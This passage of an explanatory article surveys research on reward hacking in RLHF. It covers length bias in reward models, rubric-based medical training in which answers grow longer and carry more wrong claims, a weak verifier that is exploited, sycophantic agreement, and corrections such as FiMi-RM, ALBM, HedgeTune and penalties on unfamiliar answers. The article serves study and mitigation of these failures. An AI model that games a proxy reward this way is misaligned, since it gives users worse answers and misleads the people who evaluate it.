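A developer can't find the peak from the correlation alone, as the two quality curves with the same correlation show. But Gao and colleagues predicted scores at *n* = 60,000 from results up to *n* = 1,000, because they had a second judge and could see the curve begin to bend. The prediction worked for the same model, proxy and method of selection. Such a prediction would be riskier for reinforcement learning, which may produce a kind of answer that never appeared in the earlier measurements.

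Maier and colleagues also treat a harmful fall in quality as the plausible default under continued optimization, mainly because the proxy's errors probably have heavier tails than true quality. Kwa and colleagues searched for heavy-tailed scores in two reward models and found no clear sign of them, so this part of the argument needs more evidence.

### Length as the easiest way to a higher score

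Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The two rewards were correlated on the original model's answers. Training on the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, the median of five runs. The larger model was also a stand-in for quality, and they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

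That experiment doesn't show which features changed. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the increase in reward came from length. They sorted answers from before and after training by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band. On the web questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length.

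This figure is uncertain because average length more than doubled, so few length bands contained many answers from both models. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, answers grew less and the share independent of length was 15%. With the standard penalty, the share was 27% for a set of synthetic conversations and 53% for technical questions, where the original answers were already close to the maximum length.

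Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target of 156 tokens for the web questions. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, almost as often as they preferred answers from a model trained with the real reward model (58%). Any bias the judges had towards length can't fully explain this result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges preferred those only 48% of the time, even though they averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the answers from the model trained on length alone.

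Training for length must therefore have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description instead. These results show that the reward model mostly made answers longer, but not that quality fell, since the judges preferred the trained model's longer answers.

### Longer answers and more wrong claims

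In a newer study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, or list of criteria. A second model, the verifier, checked which criteria each answer met. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria that reward it for being correct or leaving something out.

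With a strong verifier, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The model met 42.5% of the "contains" criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, but the share it met of the criteria for correctness and omissions fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three leading AI models, without access to the rubrics, then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate answers from before and after training.

| Rating | Before training | After training |
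|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges' ratings of overall quality fell below their starting level during training. If those ratings measured true quality, this would be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. When the same three models judged with the rubrics, they chose the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, but without the rubrics they chose the original model's answers on 78%. The decline therefore came mostly from what the rubrics rewarded, not from how the verifier applied them.

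The rating for factual correctness may be lower because answers made more claims, not because individual claims became less reliable. The judges' instructions tied this rating to the number of wrong claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer with three times as many claims would score lower even if the same share were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training and found that answers meeting more "contains" criteria tended to have more wrong claims (r = 0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong was no higher (r = −0.01). This fits the explanation that each added claim brings another chance of a mistake.

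They stress that these links are correlational. Training changed length, content and formatting together, and they didn't alter the balance of the rubrics to see whether the errors would disappear. They also ran each training set-up only once, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared a weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one. On the original model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three judges on 83% of criteria, and the strong verifier agreed on 92%. During training, all three judges rejected a growing share of the credit the model newly earned on criteria under GPT-4o-mini, from 39% to 65%. Under the strong verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

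With the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the model's score also peaked on HealthBench, which neither verifier had used for training. It rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 training steps, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so the decline was not visible in them. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step 350 and then stayed about level.

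## Keeping a model near the peak

A developer who knows that a reward model scores long answers too highly can correct the score or limit how strongly training optimizes for it. But too large a correction makes answers too short, and too strict a limit keeps answers from improving as much as they could.

### The credit that length deserves

Many corrections aim for a score uncorrelated with length. That target doesn't make sense, because useful facts take up words, so length is related to quality.

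Suppose again that each useful fact takes 30 words and adds one point of quality, and that padding accounts for half of the variance in length. A perfectly accurate score, which counts the useful facts, would have a correlation of 0.71 with length. To bring that correlation to zero, a developer would have to subtract one point for every 60 words. Thirty words of padding would then lower the score by half a point, as intended, but a useful fact would raise it by half a point instead of one. An equally useful fact that took 90 words to explain would lower the score by half a point. Training would discourage the model from including that fact, and answers would end up on the rising side of the quality curve, where more words would still help.

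The right correction also depends on the question. Suppose the best length is 50 words for one question and 350 for another. Each answer's quality is 9 minus the square of its distance from the best length, measured in hundreds of words. The model currently writes 100 words for the first question and 250 for the second. The reward model scores both answers as 8L − L², where L is the length in hundreds of words, so the score peaks at 400 words. The table shows where training would lead if only length changed.

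| Correction | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 words, quality −3.25 | 400 words, quality 8.75 |
| Subtract 4 points per hundred words | 200 words, quality 6.75 | 200 words, quality 6.75 |
| Subtract the whole fitted curve | 100 words, quality 8.75 | 250 words, quality 8 |
| Subtract 7 points per hundred words for the short question, 1 for the long | 50 words, quality 9 | 350 words, quality 9 |

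No constant penalty gives a better average than one of 4 points per hundred words, but that penalty suits neither question. Subtracting the whole curve removes any reason to change length, so the answers stay as they were. This works fairly well here only because the model's answers were already sensible lengths. The last correction is perfect because the developer knew which penalty each question needed. If the two penalties were swapped, both answers would have a quality of 0.

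### Fitting the reward model's curve

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* presents FiMi-RM, a correction that learns how a reward model's scores vary with answer length instead of assuming a straight line. An ordinary reward model first trains on 30,000 human comparisons and picks up a length bias. A small network, given only an answer's length, then learns to output numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. Next, the reward model trains again to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's output. Training alternates between the two models so that the small network can learn any length effect that remains.

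The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. It shows the reward model's scores rather than true quality, so the point where it flattens may not be where readers stop benefiting from length. It also pools different questions, and the plotted answers are no longer than about 300 tokens.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised accuracy from 57% to 66% on test pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer, but lowered it from 81% to 74% where they had chosen the longer one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The paper treats the second change as the removal of a shortcut, although some of those longer answers were presumably better. It also acknowledges that people may have good reasons to prefer more detail.

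The next test was best-of-8. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with the original model's, and the table gives win rates adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: win rate | Tokens | Gemma2-9B: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3% | 148 | 62.9% | 179 |
| Constant penalty per unit of length | 69.2% | 144 | 62.7% | 158 |
| ODIN (separate scores for length and quality) | 71.4% | 115 | 63.5% | 168 |
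| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 125 | 66.7% | 123 |

FiMi-RM also had the highest win rates before the adjustment, which is encouraging because AI judges often favour longer answers. But the methods differ in more than the shape of the curve they assume. Testing FiMi-RM with a straight line in place of its curve, and no other changes, would show whether the bend matters.

### Letting the question decide

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models write when a short answer is enough. Its benchmark, YapBench, pairs each of 304 prompts with the shortest answer that reviewers considered correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score is how many characters longer its reply is than that answer. Among 76 models, all from 2025 or earlier, the median excess, averaged over three kinds of prompt, ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5.

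The excess varied greatly by kind of prompt, as these medians show.

| Model | Unclear or empty message | Simple fact | One-line command or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 |

GPT-5 was almost as brief as possible on simple facts but wrote 273 extra characters when a message, such as "42", contained no clear request. A constant length penalty strong enough to remove those extra characters might make its answers to harder questions too short.

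An excess of zero on YapBench isn't necessarily best. Someone who asks for a command may welcome a sentence about what it does, but YapBench counts that sentence as excess. The benchmark also doesn't check whether replies are correct. Its scores therefore measure how far a model is from the shortest sufficient answer, not how far it is past the peak.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a correction that depends on the prompt. Their reward model, ALBM, produces a quality score that training keeps uncorrelated with length and a length score that training ties closely to it. A third part reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count. The final reward is

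quality score + (weight for this prompt × length score).

They trained it, ODIN and a third reward model on human comparisons of answers to web questions. For the third, they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. They then trained a language model with each reward model and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the uncorrected reward.

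| Reward model | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer | Wins and losses against uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 19% | 64% | – |
| Balanced data | 44% | 37% | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 45% | 39% | 28% and 31% |
| ALBM | 30% | 47% | 37% and 28% |

Balancing the data cut the average answer to 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the model before reinforcement learning, and these shorter answers clearly lost to the longer ones. This fits the argument that removing all credit for length goes too far, though GPT-4o may be biased toward longer answers.

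ALBM's advantage over an uncorrected reward model is less certain. It matched people's choices slightly more often in the main test (63.2% against 62.2%) and on one other dataset, but slightly less often on a third dataset and with two other base models. It beat both of the other corrections in all of these tests.

The prompt's weight also controls only how strongly the reward favours longer answers. It can encourage a longer answer to an open question, but the formula sets no stopping point unless the quality score falls beyond some length.

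### Editing a finished reward model

Recent reward models may already have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models pairs of answers to school maths questions, with one right answer and one wrong answer in each pair. One set used concise right answers, averaging 171 words, and the other used versions that a model had expanded to an average of 477 words. The wrong answers averaged 184 words.

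They then edited the reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for verbose and concise correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They removed the component along that direction from every answer's list before the model scored the answer. The table shows how often each model scored the right answer higher.

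| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, often preferred a wrong answer to a right but wordy one. A reader might reasonably prefer 171 words to 477, but not if the shorter answer is wrong. For three of these models, the edit recovered much of the lost accuracy on wordy answers and barely lowered their accuracy on concise ones. DeBERTa's score fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, but its earlier score was high because it rewarded length, and it did no better than chance on concise answers.

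In a best-of-64 test on school maths, the edit raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa. On these ordinary answers, the newer models' scores barely correlated with length even before the edit. Their bias against wordiness was large only on the artificially expanded answers, so a developer who checked only natural responses could easily have missed it.

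The same kind of edit worked for hedges. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a right answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points before the edit and close to zero after it. The edited models still tended to favor the direct version when they could identify the answer as right.

Agreement with the user was much harder to correct. In one test, AllenAI-Llama-8B gave in to a user's wrong suggestion 50% of the time before the edit and 36% after it. But the model also became less likely to correct its own mistake when the user suggested the right answer, which it did 83% of the time before the edit and 37% after. Because agreeing with the user is often right, a developer can't simply remove agreement the way they would remove padding.

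### Choosing when to stop

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and select less strongly. HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the best *n* in best-of-n. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true-quality scores. It replaces each proxy score with its rank *u*, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The rank of the answer that best-of-n picks has the density n × u^(n−1), so if q(u) is the average quality at rank *u*, the average quality of the chosen answer is

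∫ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, from 0 to 1.

HedgeTune finds the *n* at which this average stops rising. One sample of rated answers is enough for every value of *n*, so HedgeTune doesn't have to run best-of-n for each one.

Suppose q(u) = 10u − 6u²⁰. Quality rises with the score until about the 88th percentile, then falls to 4 at the top. The average quality is 10n/(n + 1) − 6n/(n + 20), which peaks at n = 7.

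| Answers drawn | 1 | 4 | 7 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 4.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but sometimes a lower one. In the summarization test described earlier, where the proxy misranked only the top 5% of answers, the tuned version got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once *n* reached about 50. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was not to select at all.

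Calibrating *n* is difficult because someone has to rate enough answers near the top of the ranking. On average, the answer that best-of-500 picks ranks above 99.8% of the others, and a sample of 1,000 contains only about two that high. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all, which a larger reward model could score but people could not. They suggest using an AI judge or an expensive reward model for this one-time calibration. Any bias the judge or reward model has toward long answers would affect the choice of *n*.

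### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a form of best-of-n that needs far less information about quality. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Its predictions tend to be worse for unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's reward and picks the answer with the highest adjusted reward. A developer needs no quality ratings to train the network, only prompts and the model's own answers.

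The researchers trained the network on answers to school maths questions and tested it on those questions and two harder sets. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly.

| Test | Reward alone, best *n* | Reward alone, *n* = 512 | Reward minus penalty, *n* = 512 | Penalty alone, *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Competition maths | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
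| Hard mixed reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that wasn't in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. On school maths, the penalty removed most of the fall and beat the best result from the reward alone. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. This may suit maths, where a typical answer is often right and in the expected format, but it is less clear that the most typical essay or piece of advice is the best.

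The developer also has to decide how much weight to give the penalty. Accuracy on school maths at *n* = 512 was 72.5% when the penalty made up 20% of the combined score and 81.0% when it made up 80%. Finding out which weight was better required knowing the correct answers.

In the straight-line example, natural responses average 150 words and quality peaks at 300. Suppose the penalty is λ times the square of an answer's distance from the natural average, in standard deviations. With λ = 1, the corrected score peaks at about 190 words, with λ = 0.25 at exactly 300, and with λ = 0.125 at 450, where quality is no better than at 150. The best answers in this example are unusual, so penalizing unfamiliar answers too heavily would keep the model short of the peak.

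### Varying or grouping a rubric's criteria

A developer who trains on rubrics could hide a random half of the criteria at each step, a form of *rubric dropout*, to make any single criterion harder for the model to exploit. But if the score is a simple sum, this halves each answer's average score, so an answer that won before still wins on average. If 90% of the weight rewards answers for including content, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, random dropout doesn't correct that imbalance.

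Grouping the criteria can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a rubric gives 1 point for mentioning each of five symptoms and 0.1 for describing each one correctly. An answer that mentions all five but gets two wrong scores 5.3, while one that mentions only three and describes them all correctly scores 3.3. If each pair of criteria earns its 1.1 points only when the answer meets both, the two symptoms described wrongly earn nothing and both answers score 3.3. A small deduction for each wrong claim would put the shorter answer ahead. Grouping requires someone to work out which claims would be wrong and how much each mistake matters, whereas dropout requires no new knowledge of quality.

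### When readers need different answers

Measuring the peak directly takes many ratings. If ratings of similar answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, we need about 250 ratings at each of two lengths to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between them. Testing three lengths on 20 kinds of question would take 15,000 ratings, and a new model might need another round.

Even perfect measurements would not make one length right for readers who need different lengths. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer, but a developer can't do that with users' questions. Suppose two people ask the same question, one is best served by 100 words and the other by 500, and quality again falls with the square of the distance from each reader's best length. The best single length is 300 words, which gives both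 readers an answer of quality 5 instead of 9. Correcting the reward model can't fix this unless it also has information about the reader.

A chatbot could instead give the 100-word answer and offer the rest. If having to ask for more lowers the quality by one point for the second reader, the two readers get answers that score 9 and 8 instead of 5 and 5. But this only works for details that readers know they need. Someone who asks how to sleep better may not think to ask when to see a doctor, so the short answer should include that.
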